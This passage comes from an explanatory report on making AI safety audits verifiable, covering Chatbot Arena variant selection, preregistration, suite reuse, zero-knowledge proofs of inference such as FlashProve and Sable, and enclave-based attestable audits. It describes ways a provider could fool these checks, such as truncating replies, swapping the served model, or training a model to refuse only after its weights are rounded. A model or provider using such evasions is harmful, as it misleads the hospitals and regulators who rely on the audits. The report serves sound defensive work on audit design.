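The 76% is probably too high for variants of a single model, which tend to fail on the same requests. If all ten behaved identically, the figure would be 13%. The auditor rarely knows where the true chance lies between these two figures, but can guard against the risk by testing the winner again on 200 fresh requests. If the provider may submit only one variant to this second round, its chance of getting a bad model through both rounds falls from 76% to about 10%.

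Chatbot Arena shows that companies select in this way when the rules allow it. Singh and colleagues found that the site let a few providers test many variants in private and publish only the score they preferred. Of the variants tested privately between January and March 2025, they counted 27 from Meta before the release of its Llama 4 models, ten from Google, and none from academic labs.

To see what a provider could gain from multiple submissions, researchers submitted the same model to the leaderboard twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four models from other companies or labs ranked between them. Each score had a margin of about 20 points either way, so chance could easily explain the difference. A provider that could hide the lower score would have gained those four places without improving its model. When the researchers submitted two different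 versions of a larger model, the scores were 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. As they disclose, many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and made the models in these experiments. Still, the best of several noisy scores is on average higher than a single one, whoever runs the experiment.

Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to cap how many variants a provider can test at once, for example at three.

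### Registering runs in advance

In an attestation scheme, the provider could register every run before it starts. It would log the variant's manifest, the suite's commitment, the pass mark and a run number, and add the result afterwards. An entry with no result after a week would count as a failure, so the provider could not hide a bad run by abandoning it. The hospital could then see that the clean record was run 7 of 10 and that the other nine had failed.

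The auditor can also send more requests if she knows the number of variants beforehand. She needs 299 requests to have less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures from a model that fails 1% of the time. With ten such variants, she needs 528 to keep the chance below 5% that any of them passes.

Scientists call this kind of record preregistration, and use it to separate predictions from explanations they came up with after seeing the data. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that the venues that publish AI research do not require it, and recommends that they do, although researchers in other fields report that it can add stress and lengthen projects. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting on AI tests, has a preregistration field that records whether a public, verifiable plan existed before anyone built the evaluation, and whether that plan set out the intended claims and the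 criteria for including or excluding tasks. For the hospital's suite, such a plan would show whether the auditor dropped any requests because the model had failed them.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) is an example of committing to tests before the results can be known. P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result, and language models make this easy because a researcher can always try another model or setting. The study began with a pilot on 14 existing models. On March 25, 2026, the researchers registered their datasets, 11 configurations, the rules for reading and excluding outputs, and the criteria for which future models would count. They then tested the six eligible models that came out later. They could not have seen these results before registering, because the models did not yet exist.

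This is the reverse of the order that Luck and colleagues recommend. Fixing the tests first guards against a researcher choosing tests to suit the model. A provider might instead tune its model to the tests, which is a reason to fix the model first. An auditor can guard against both by publishing a commitment to her suite, waiting for the provider to commit to its model, and then revealing the suite. But a suite stored for weeks can leak, which cannot happen to a sample the auditor has not yet drawn.

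An AI experiment may cost a dollar and take half a minute to run. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that this is a reason to register experiments, because high costs no longer discourage researchers from trying again and again, and something else has to. Some researchers instead think it makes registration pointless. The paper acknowledges that researchers can manipulate registration, and it proposes a template in which they disclose their pilot tests, including how many versions of a prompt they tried and on which models.

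Such disclosure relies on the provider's honesty. A provider with its own copy of the suite could test ten variants in private, register the one that passed and report a single run. The register is therefore useful only if the provider cannot run the tests without the auditor. This is another reason for her to reveal the requests only after the provider has registered the run.

### Reusing a suite

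Writing 2,000 good requests is expensive, so the auditor will want to reuse them. How much reuse harms the results depends on how the provider chooses the models it submits.

The easy case is when the provider lists its models before seeing any results. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound, which combines Hoeffding's inequality with a correction for the number of models. If *k* models take a test of *n* randomly drawn items, the probability that any of their scores is more than ε away from its true value is at most 2*k*·exp(−2ε²*n*). The margin of error ε therefore grows slowly with the number of models. With 2,000 items and 95% confidence, it is 3.0 percentage points for one model, 4.6 for 100 and 5.7 for 10,000.

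The bound no longer applies if the provider looks at each score before deciding what to submit next. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that a test score is a fair estimate only if the model is independent of the test items. A provider that adjusts its model in response to a score passes information about the items into the next model. It can do this without intending to cheat, by keeping the changes that raised the score and discarding the rest.

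We can use one of their arguments to quantify the damage. If the auditor answers only "pass" or "fail", there are at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible histories after ten answers, so a provider with a fixed strategy might submit at most 1,024 different models next. The bound for 1,024 models gives a margin of 5.2 points for that next model. After 100 answers there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible histories, and the margin is 13.5 points, compared with 4.6 for 100 models fixed in advance. Exact scores widen the margin much faster. A score out of 2,000 has 2,001 possible values, so the margin reaches 14.1 points after only ten exact scores.

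These margins are guarantees, and the actual error may be much smaller. But Blum and Hardt show that a determined participant can make the error large. They simulated a contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, with 4,000 hidden answers behind the public leaderboard and 8,000 more in reserve. Their attacker submitted random guesses and combined the ones that happened to score well. The combined entry scored much better than chance on the leaderboard but was right only about half the time on the reserve. The error grows with √(*k*/*n*) under this attack and with √(log *k*/*n*) for models fixed in advance. For *k* = 100 submissions and *n* = 2,000 items, ignoring constant factors, these errors are 22 points and 5 points.

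Blum and Hardt also looked at a real Kaggle contest, in which 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions to predict the quality of photographs. The public scores differed from the scores on reserved data by no more than chance would explain. They suggest that reuse is sometimes harmless because participants who only check whether their latest entry clearly beats their previous best learn very little about the hidden answers.

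Their remedy, the Ladder, enforces this behaviour. It releases a new score only if an entry beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. In the simulated attack, it kept the error small. But a participant can weaken it by using several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An auditor who used the Ladder would therefore have to treat a provider, its subsidiaries and its partners as one participant.

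Dwork and colleagues propose a different filter. An analyst submits a result from her own data, and the algorithm compares it with the result on the hidden test set. If the two are close, the algorithm tells her only that they agree; otherwise, it gives her the hidden result with random noise added. In the hospital's case, the provider would report the refusal rate on its own test requests. If the auditor's rate was similar, she would confirm this without disclosing her figure.

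In a safety audit, a provider whose model explained how to make a poison needs to know which request prompted the answer so that it can fix the fault, whereas a leaderboard contestant needs only a score. But the provider can then train on that request, which makes a later pass on it weak evidence about similar ones. The auditor could split the suite, reporting every failure on, say, 500 requests so that the provider can learn from them, and giving only an overall pass or fail on the other 1,500 until she replaces them.

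## Proving the test run with zero-knowledge proofs

To check the provider's 2,000 answers by running the model again, the auditor would need the weights, which the provider won't share. With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider instead writes the model's calculation as a long list of equations and proves that they hold for the weights it committed to. Most of a language model's calculation is matrix multiplication, which suits this approach well. The remaining steps, and the rounding that ordinary hardware does, are harder to handle.

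### Turning a model into equations

Models normally calculate with floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so repeated runs can differ slightly. A proof needs a calculation with exactly one correct result, so *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) converts the weights and all intermediate values to integers and fixes a rule for every rounding.

The proof system then works with these integers modulo a prime number, so they wrap around like hours on a clock. On a 13-hour clock, 2 and 15 are the same hour, so a provider could swap one for the other and every equation would still hold. Solberg's prime is about 2.1 billion, and some sums in a large model can reach half that. He therefore limits every quantity and proves that nothing within those limits can wrap around.

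A toy model can illustrate how to prove a matrix product. It represents each token (a numbered piece of text) by two numbers. Matrix A holds the values for two tokens, matrix B holds the weights, and the provider claims that C is their product.

```
A = 1  2     B = 5  6     C = 19  22
    3  4         7  8         43  50
```

1. The auditor picks two random numbers, say 3 and 2. She uses the 3 to mix the rows of C, taking −2 times the top row plus 3 times the bottom row, which gives (91, 106). She uses the 2 to mix those two entries, taking −1 times the left one plus 2 times the right one, which gives 121.
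2. If C is correct, A and B must lead to the same number. Mixing the rows of A in the same way gives (7, 8), mixing the columns of B gives (7, 9), and 7 × 7 + 8 × 9 is indeed 121.
3. The provider proves this sum with a formula. The entries 7 and 8 are the values of 7 + *k* at *k* = 0 and *k* = 1, and the entries 7 and 9 are the values of 7 + 2*k*. The provider multiplies the two expressions and sends 49 + 21*k* + 2*k*². The auditor checks that the values at 0 and 1, which are 49 and 72, add up to 121.
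4. She picks another random number, say *k* = 5, where the formula gives 204. The two expressions should then equal 12 and 17, and 12 × 17 is 204. She checks the 17 against the commitment to the weights. The 12 becomes the claim to check in the layer before, and so on back to the request, which she knows.

Suppose the provider had claimed 51 in the bottom right corner of C. Step 1 would then give 127, and the provider would need a formula whose two values add up to 127. The true formula's values don't, and a false formula can agree with the true one at no more than two values of *k*. Sable draws its random numbers from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities, so there is practically no chance that the auditor picks one of those two.

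Cryptographers call this method sumcheck. It saves no work on matrices this small. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, but the auditor needs only twelve rounds like steps 3 and 4 to check the result.

Sumcheck doesn't cover steps such as the exponentials that turn a model's scores into probabilities. For those, the provider uses a public table that lists the correct output for every permitted input, and proves that each input-output pair it used is in the table. If the calculation used rows 3, 5 and 3 again, the auditor picks a random number, such as 10, and the provider shows that 1/(10−3) + 1/(10−5) + 1/(10−3) equals the table's total, 2/(10−3) + 1/(10−5). The numerators in the table's total count how often each row was used. A pair outside the table would add a fraction on the left with no match on the right.

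The counts also wrap around at the prime, about 2.1 billion, so if a provider used the same false pair that many times, its count would be zero and the pair would go unnoticed. A text of 16,384 tokens needs around 700 billion lookups in Sable, more than enough for a provider to do this, so Solberg splits the lookups into batches smaller than the prime.

The commitment to the weights has to support step 4. A plain Merkle tree isn't enough, because it reveals individual weights and the 17 is a mixture of all the weights in B. Sable therefore stretches the weights with an error-correcting code before hashing them. The encoded versions of any two different sets of weights differ in at least half of their positions, so a limited number of random spot checks is enough to expose a mixture that doesn't come from the committed weights. The provider makes this commitment once and uses it for every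 later proof. Liang and colleagues' method instead relies on the discrete logarithm problem, which a large quantum computer could solve, so it is less suited to long-lived records.

In practice the provider derives each random number from a hash of everything in the proof so far, so the auditor doesn't have to send any. The provider cannot know a number before it has fixed the claim that the number will test. The finished proof is a file that anyone can check later.

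Values like 12 and 17 also reveal a little about the weights, so a zero-knowledge system has to mask them, which Sable doesn't do yet. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, and ten runs of the hospital's suite would exceed that number. He therefore recommends the current version for models whose weights are already public.

### The first proved evaluations

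South and colleagues were the first to demonstrate proved test results end to end for many kinds of model. Their software converts a model into a fixed set of equations and produces two keys, a large one for making proofs and a small one for checking them. The provider runs the tests at normal speed, stores the inputs and outputs, and later makes one proof per input. Every proof contains the hash of the weights, so a checker can confirm that all the tests used the same model.

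They describe three ways to package these proofs:

- **A simple bundle.** The provider publishes all the proofs with the model's outputs, and anyone can calculate the score. Outsiders can also look for other problems in the outputs, such as worse results for one group of people, but a competitor could train a copycat model on them.
- **One proof that all the others are valid.** This leaves a single proof to check. It still exposes the outputs and costs extra computation, so South and colleagues see a use for it mainly on blockchains.
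- **One proof of the score alone.** The outputs stay secret, but somebody has to audit the code that calculates the score, and each new type of test needs new code.

With a proof of the score alone, nobody outside could read the answers and notice that the evaluation was poor.

Proving time rose steeply with model size. A network with 3,600 parameters took 0.3 seconds per proof. A version of nanoGPT, a small language model, with 250,000 parameters took 2,781 seconds and needed a 219 GB proving key, although checking the proof took under three seconds. Each proof covered a single generated token. If each of the 2,000 refusals were 100 tokens long, the provider would need 200,000 proofs, which would take more than 17 years on one machine. South and colleagues point out that the proofs can run in parallel, since the provider already has the whole text. Even so, *TopLoc* (2025) put the time for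 a 2,000-token reply at about 23 days to prove and 18 days to check.

A provider doesn't need a separate proof for every token. Once a reply exists, the model can process the request and the reply together in one pass and compute, at each position, which token should come next. The provider then proves that one pass and shows that the reply contains exactly those tokens. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) similarly certifies the finished output sequence rather than each step of its generation. It proved about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 86 for Google's Gemma 3. Spreading the work over several machines raised the speed to as much as 1,855 tokens per minute.

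### FlashProve

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source research prototype for much larger models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that the company built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare and tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Maverick has 400 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only about 17 billion of them.

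On one H100 data-centre graphics processor (GPU), FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second. By Anthropic's figures, an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). That makes FlashProve more than 5,000 times as fast. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 MB, and checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one. The provider also needs 39 minutes to commit to the weights. That commitment can be used for only about 16 million requests, because it can hide the weights for a limited number of proofs.

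With these figures, we can estimate the cost of the hospital's test. If each of the 2,000 requests, including its reply, fills 1,024 tokens:

| Item | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Proving | 2,048,000 tokens at 110 per second | 5.2 hours on one H100 |
| Storage | 2,000 × 18.78 MB | 37.6 GB |
| Checking | 2,000 × 17 seconds | 9.4 hours on 24 threads |

Checking takes longer than proving here, mostly because the 24 threads work on one proof at a time. A single thread can check a proof in only 21 seconds, so the auditor could give each thread its own proof and finish in about half an hour, if the threads don't slow each other down.

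Anthropic found that proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a widely used program for running models, needs for the same text, and 94 times as much under the heaviest load. Ticong notes in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that this compares proving with processing a prompt. Models process prompts faster than they generate text, so the ratio for a whole exchange would be lower. A factor of 94 is acceptable for a test that runs once per release, because it turns a few minutes of GPU time into several hours. It would be much harder to justify for every question from every patient.

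Anthropic used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. It also wrote a slow verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The fast verifier, written in C++, has no such guarantee, but it agreed with the Lean verifier on every test proof. The program that makes the proofs has no formal guarantee either. A bug there shouldn't allow a false claim past a sound verifier, but it could leak the weights or leave an honest provider without a proof. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, so someone still has to read the Lean statements and compare them with the paper and the code. For an important attestation, the auditor could run the slow verifier as well.

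### What a FlashProve proof covers

By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the single token that follows a given text, which is not enough for a refusal test. The provider could write "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" after a harmful request, present the whole text as the input, and prove that the model would add a full stop. The proof would be valid even though the provider, not the model, wrote the refusal.

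Anthropic also tested a setting that checks every token of a reply, and found no measurable difference in speed. This setting accepts tokens that are not the model's first choice, within limits the user sets. A model that would normally begin its answer with "Sure" may still give "Sorry" a fair probability, so with loose limits a refusal written by another model could pass. Ticong likewise warns that acceptance under this setting doesn't establish how the text was generated.

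According to Solberg, if someone cuts a reply short, the shortened reply also passes. If the model gives a warning and then complies, a provider could cut the reply after the warning and have it counted as a refusal. The auditor should therefore require that the proof cover every token, that each token be the model's first choice, and that the reply include the model's end-of-answer marker.

The proof also identifies the model only by its commitment. Ticong notes that customers need to get this value from someone they trust, because a dishonest service could give them the commitment to a cheaper model, along with valid proofs. The hospital can take the value from the auditor's signed record. It may never learn whether the commitment belongs to the model the provider advertises, but it can make sure that the tests and its own service use the same commitment.

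Some limits would prevent the hospital from using the present version of FlashProve. Infobae reports that it handles at most 1,024 tokens, which a long system prompt could use up by itself, and that it works only with mixture-of-experts models. It hides the weights but not the model's architecture, and the time a proof takes might reveal something about the weights. Anthropic doesn't maintain the code and has announced no plans to use it in its commercial services.

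### The gap between the integer model and the served model

FlashProve proves the behaviour of an integer version of Llama 4 Maverick that always picks the most likely token. Anthropic compared this version with 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point runs, and none matched the integer model's first choice at every position.

Solberg reports that on two sets of ordinary text, the integer model's first-choice token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. If mismatches occurred independently at the lower rate, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match throughout. A failed match is therefore poor evidence that a provider swapped the model.

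A provider can therefore give the hospital a valid proof that the integer model refused 2,000 requests, then serve the floating-point model, which might comply with some of them. The provider could run the suite on both versions and publish every request on which the verdicts differ. Only the integer results would come with a proof, but a small number of differences would be some evidence that the attestation also holds for the floating-point model.

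The provider could also serve the integer model itself. Solberg wrote software that does this for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. With one user at a time, it generated text slightly faster than an ordinary 8-bit version. With 32 users at a time, it generated text at 79% of that version's speed and took 2.7 times as long to process the prompts.

The integer model is also somewhat worse. Its first choice of next token matched the 16-bit model's at 86.3% of positions in a set of Wikipedia articles. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher, compared with 0.7% higher for an ordinary 8-bit version. On two newer Qwen models, the integer versions scored within 1.7 points of the originals on a general knowledge exam and a set of school maths problems. But one of them began 527 of its 1,319 maths answers with step-by-step working, compared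 with 92 for the original. A change like this barely affects a maths score, but a refusal can depend on how an answer begins, so the provider would have to test the integer model for refusals from scratch. The hospital wants that test anyway if it will use the integer model.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) keeps the floating-point model and checks its results approximately instead of exactly. (Song is an independent researcher, and the project isn't Anthropic's.) The provider commits to its actual weights, number formats and hidden prompts, and records intermediate values while the model runs normally. The provider then proves a random sample of the steps, and the verifier accepts each result if it lies within the rounding error expected from the hardware.

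The sample has to be large enough to catch a provider that keeps trying. If half of the computation is bad, 105 random checks all miss it with probability 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. Song allows the provider 2⁶⁴ attempts, which leaves it about a 1 in 2⁴¹ chance of escaping detection. There are three separate groups of 105 checks, for a total of 315. Catching a provider that falsifies only a tenth of the computation takes 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times as much work.

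At the default setting, a provider can replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass. Song chose this setting to catch providers that save money by using a smaller or more heavily rounded model, which changes nearly the whole computation. The setting is much too loose to support a claim of "2,000 out of 2,000". Replacing the first ten words of a reply can turn an answer into a refusal, and even the stricter setting might miss this in a 100-word reply.

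### How the systems compare

| System | Largest or main models tested | What the proof covers | Proving speed | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | One token, or every token under a looser rule | 110 tokens per second | 17 seconds for 1,024 tokens |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | The whole reply, including random sampling and where it stops | 44 tokens per second | 19 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
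| DeepProve | GPT-2 and Gemma 3 | Every generated token | 174 and 86 tokens per minute | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | Several models up to 13 billion parameters | A score on the auditor's texts | 131 seconds for 512 tokens at 13 billion parameters, measured operations only | Under half a second, measured operations only |

The last row is not comparable with the others. Liang and colleagues timed individual operations on synthetic data of the right dimensions and added up the times according to how often each model uses each operation, rather than timing a proof for a complete model on real text. The other rows come from different hardware and models, so they show roughly what is feasible but can't be used to rank the methods.

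Sable covers the needs of the hospital's test best. It proves where a reply ends, and it handles random sampling by deriving the random seed from a number that the client supplies, so the provider can't try seeds until the model refuses. Sable can also handle texts of 16,384 tokens. Long texts take more time per token because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. One text of that length took 398 seconds, while four texts of 4,096 tokens took 253 seconds in total. Solberg estimates that a request of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices, so 2,000 of them would cost $128. But each proof is about 135 MiB, and a provider with secret weights would have to wait for a zero-knowledge version.

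Proofs could also become much smaller. A provider can prove that it ran the verifier on a large proof and that the verifier accepted it, then publish only the second, shorter proof. Solberg has built only the hashing part of this.

### Judges, tools and long agent runs

The proofs so far cover what the model wrote, but the hospital's claim is that all 2,000 answers were refusals. If a simple program decides this, for example by looking for certain phrases, the provider can add the program to the equations with little extra computation. If a judge model decides, it needs its own commitment and proof, and the proof must also show that the judge received the agreed instructions and the exact answer the tested model gave. If the judge also processes 1,024 tokens per answer and takes as long to prove as Llama 4 Maverick, the total proving time for the hospital's test doubles to about 10.3 hours.

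The proof takes less computation if it leaves out the judge. The provider proves that the model produced the answers and gives them to the auditor, who runs the judge and signs the verdicts. The hospital then has to trust the auditor to score the answers, but it already trusts her to choose the requests. Publishing the answers would let anyone repeat the scoring, but any answer that failed the test might contain instructions for making a poison.

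Tests of code generation are harder to prove. South and colleagues ran nanoGPT on a sample of HumanEval, a set of programming problems. They explain that a provider who wanted to keep the code secret would have to prove that the model generated each token, that the tokens are in the right order, and that the finished program was executed correctly. A provider who publishes the code doesn't need to prove its execution, since anyone can run it.

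When a model uses tools, the provider controls part of what the model reads. Suppose a model with web search gets a harmful request and looks up a chemical. A proof can show that the model refused after reading a particular search result, but Song states that FlashProve-Next does not prove that tool outputs are true. The provider could have inserted a page that says "this request is illegal". To prevent this, the auditor can run the search tool herself during the test and sign each result, and the proof can refer to the signed text.

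An agent may call tools dozens of times before it finishes a task. If the agent only adds to its text, the provider can prove the whole run in one pass. Fifty steps of 1,000 tokens each make 50,000 tokens, which would take less than eight minutes at FlashProve's speed if FlashProve could handle texts that long. Many agents also delete or summarise old material to save space, as Claude Code did when it discarded the model's earlier reasoning. After each change, the model reads a different text, so the provider has to prove a new pass. In the worst case, each of the 50 steps needs a new pass over everything so far. That makes 1,275,000 tokens, which would take more than three hours to prove for a single task.

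The provider would also have to prove that the software around the model deleted the right passages, called the right tools and passed on their results unchanged. That software is ordinary code that uses files, network connections and timers, and none of the four systems in the table covers it. An enclave can run such code with few changes.

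## Proving the test run with trusted hardware

With an enclave, the provider runs the test as ordinary software and the hardware signs a record of that software, so the provider doesn't have to turn the model into equations. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this when the provider won't share its weights and the auditor won't share her tests.

### How an attestable audit works

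1. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates a pair of encryption keys. The hardware signs a hash of the image together with the public key.
2. The provider checks the hash and encrypts its weights so that only this enclave can read them.
3. The auditor does the same with her test code and data.
4. The enclave runs the tests in a sandbox, a closed-off area from which faulty or malicious code can't interfere with the rest. The tests produce a single overall result.
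5. The enclave hashes the weights, the test code and the data. The hardware signs the record, and the enclave publishes it in a transparency log and shuts down.

The hardware measures only the image that the enclave started from. The weights and tests are loaded later, so the software in the image has to hash them and pass the hashes on for signing. A mistake in that software could result in a valid signature on an incorrect record.

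When the hospital later asks a question, a new enclave fetches the audit record from the log, loads the model and stops if the model's hash differs from the recorded one. Otherwise, it returns the answer with a signature that covers the model, the question, the answer and the audit score. If the answer is dangerous, the hospital can prove to a regulator that the audited model produced it.

If the model is too big for the enclave, an extra step comes first. A separate enclave rounds the weights to fewer bits, which engineers call quantizing, and signs the hashes of both versions. The whole scheme therefore has four kinds of signature:

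| Signature | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | The encryption key belongs to an enclave running the published image | Whether the image contains mistakes |
| Preparation | The published code made the rounded weights from the full ones | Whether the two versions behave alike |
| Audit | This model got this result on these tests | Whether the tests were any good |
| Reply | The model with this audit record gave this answer to this question | Whether the answer is right |

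The audit signature has to cover the test result. Schnabl and colleagues write that it does, but in their step-by-step listing the signature covers only the hashes of the model and the tests, and the result is published separately. If a programmer implemented the listing as written, somebody could change a reported 1,940 refusals to 2,000 without invalidating the signature.

Schnabl and colleagues set six security goals for the design:

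- **Model verifiability:** the attestation includes hashes of the model's weights and code.
- **Audit verifiability:** each result belongs to an approved version of the tests.
- **Confidentiality:** the weights and the tests stay secret.
- **Transparency:** the hashes, the software image and its build instructions are public, so anyone can rebuild the image and compare hashes.
- **Statelessness:** every session starts in a fresh enclave with empty memory, so nothing from one user's prompts can reach the next user.
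- **Output verifiability:** a user can check that a reply came from the audited model.

The biggest advantage of an enclave over a zero-knowledge proof is that it can keep the tests confidential. A provider has to see a request before it can produce a zero-knowledge proof of the answer, but in an enclave the model can answer 2,000 requests that the provider never reads. The auditor can then reuse those requests, although each published score reveals a little about them. Limiting the output to one result also protects the provider, because the auditor's code can leak little of the model's weights through it.

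The design does not protect against an operator who cuts off the enclave's network connection. A provider that runs the machine could therefore stop a bad result from reaching the log, unless it had to register each run beforehand.

### The prototype

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, using only CPUs. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, with its weights rounded to 4 bits. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge (MMLU), summarising and toxic replies. For comparison, they also ran the 4-bit model without an enclave on the same number of CPU cores, and a 16-bit version on a GPU.

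| | Enclave | Processor without enclave | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues put the cost of inference in an enclave at 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but the prices in the table imply about 48 times. The lower figure matches the ratio for a CPU without an enclave ($2.61, against $0.12 for the GPU). The enclave slowed the model by only 10%, but it doubled the price because it needed a larger machine. The rest of the difference comes from using a CPU instead of a GPU.

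For a small model, this is slow but affordable. If each of the hospital's 2,000 refusals were 100 tokens long, generating them all would take 30 hours and cost about $11.60, compared with about 17 minutes and 24 cents on the GPU.

### Testing a rounded version of the model

The prototype's enclave was too small for the full model, so the provider would have to test the rounded version and might then serve the original. The preparation signature proves that the rounded version came from the original. Schnabl and colleagues argue that this makes the audit a valid approximation, but its accuracy depends on the property being tested.

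The rounded model did worse than the GPU model on MMLU, though the size of the gap is uncertain. The rounded model's accuracy rises from 51.4% to 57.4% if you leave out answers that the scoring program couldn't read. The paper gives both 54.6% and 58.9% for the GPU model and doesn't explain the difference.

The toxicity results differ by one reply, with 12 toxic replies out of 500 (2.4%) in one case and 13 (2.6%) in the other. With so few toxic replies, the true rates could still differ by about two percentage points, or 40 of the hospital's 2,000 requests. In a separate comparison, a 2-bit version gave the fewest toxic replies, 10 out of 500, but it also gave more unreadable answers on MMLU. Unreadable text contains no harmful instructions, so severe rounding can make a model look safer than the original.

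A provider that wants to claim "2,000 out of 2,000" for the full model should either test that model or serve the rounded one it tested. Otherwise, a dishonest provider could train a model that becomes more cautious once its weights are rounded, then test the rounded version and serve the full one.

### Enclaves with GPUs

Larger enclaves have made this substitution mostly unnecessary. In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues noted that GPU enclaves couldn't yet span several GPUs and expected a GPU version to have an overhead of about five times, but both limits have since changed.

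NVIDIA's Hopper chips have a mode that protects eight GPUs and four switches together but doesn't encrypt the links between the GPUs. Its newer Blackwell chips encrypt those links too, for up to eight GPUs. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up 800 GB in 16-bit form, so it fits in the roughly 1,460 GB of usable memory on eight Blackwell B200 chips without being rounded to lower precision. According to NVIDIA, its Vera Rubin system extends the protection to a full rack of 72 GPUs.

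In a GPU enclave, the main processor runs a virtual machine whose memory the host can't read. The processor and the GPUs encrypt everything they send one another. The auditor checks two signed reports, one for the virtual machine and one for the GPUs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on the same machine with this protection on and off. The protection reduced the throughput of MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, by about 1.5% on four B200s and 3% on eight.

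Protection doesn't slow calculations inside the GPU, but it does slow communication. Every command to a GPU takes at least 12 microseconds longer, and traffic between GPUs is slower. In an artificial test that sent about 181 small commands per step, protection made each step take 2.4 times as long. When Asad and Grunseid bundled the commands into one, the extra time fell to 4%. Unmodified software can therefore run much slower. SGLang, a program for serving models, lost 34% to 39% of its throughput with one small model when run without changes.

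The overhead also depends on reply length. On eight GPUs it was about 14% for replies of 256 tokens and about 1% for 2,048 tokens. Refusals are short, so the overhead for the hospital's suite could be close to 14%, but that hardly matters for a test that takes minutes.

Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential computing company, and independent measurements on older chips are less favourable. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two models on one H100 and found that protection reduced throughput by 15% and 17.5%. They advise operators to reserve 15% to 25% extra capacity. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that on an H200 the overhead is high for short inputs and small batches and shrinks as inputs and batches grow. An auditor can therefore reduce the overhead by sending requests in large batches, but a hospital that needs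 an answer for one waiting patient can't.

The hardware is easier to find than a service that uses it. *Beyond Training* examined the interfaces of AWS, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in September 2026 and found that none offers answers from an attested enclave. The paper attributes this to product decisions, not missing technology. However, Microsoft runs a confidential AI service with a public policy that lists the approved models and system prompts, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*.

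### Trusting the hardware and software

The auditor can check the nonce in an enclave's report using only her own random number, but she has to rely on companies and people to check the manufacturer's certificate and the software hash.

A valid certificate is useful only if the manufacturer designed the chip properly and kept its secrets. A GPU enclave usually involves two manufacturers, one for the processor and one for the GPU. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a computer rental system that also requires trust in the Intel service that checks the processor's reports. In the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, Amazon supplied both the enclave technology and the machine, so the hospital would depend on one company for both.

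Firmware, the low-level software that manages the enclave, can have flaws that the manufacturer discovers only later. In August 2026, Intel published updates for high-severity vulnerabilities in the firmware of TDX, its technology for protected virtual machines (Intel, 2026). An attestation should therefore record the firmware version, so that when a flaw is found, the auditor can find every attestation made on the affected version and decide which tests to repeat.

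The software hash is useful only if somebody has read the software. Anyone can rebuild the published image and confirm that its hash matches, but it will match even if the program is faulty. The test code is harder to check because it is secret. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the auditor shows it only to the regulator, so the hospital has to rely on the regulator to check it.

Bigger systems give the auditor more to check. An NVIDIA talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) described the difficulty of attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as a single system. In October 2026 NVIDIA announced a protected mode for some existing racks. According to Super Protocol (2026), customers using this mode have to build and secure the operating system themselves. The auditor would then have to review that operating system too.

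The hospital also has to trust whoever guards the machine. Enclaves are meant to withstand hostile software, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns that they are not designed to withstand someone with physical access. Schnabl and colleagues said their design resists physical attackers too, because the hardware encrypts the enclave's memory. Attacks published since then have weakened that argument for Intel and AMD processors, which the group names as alternatives to Amazon's.

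### Attacks on enclaves

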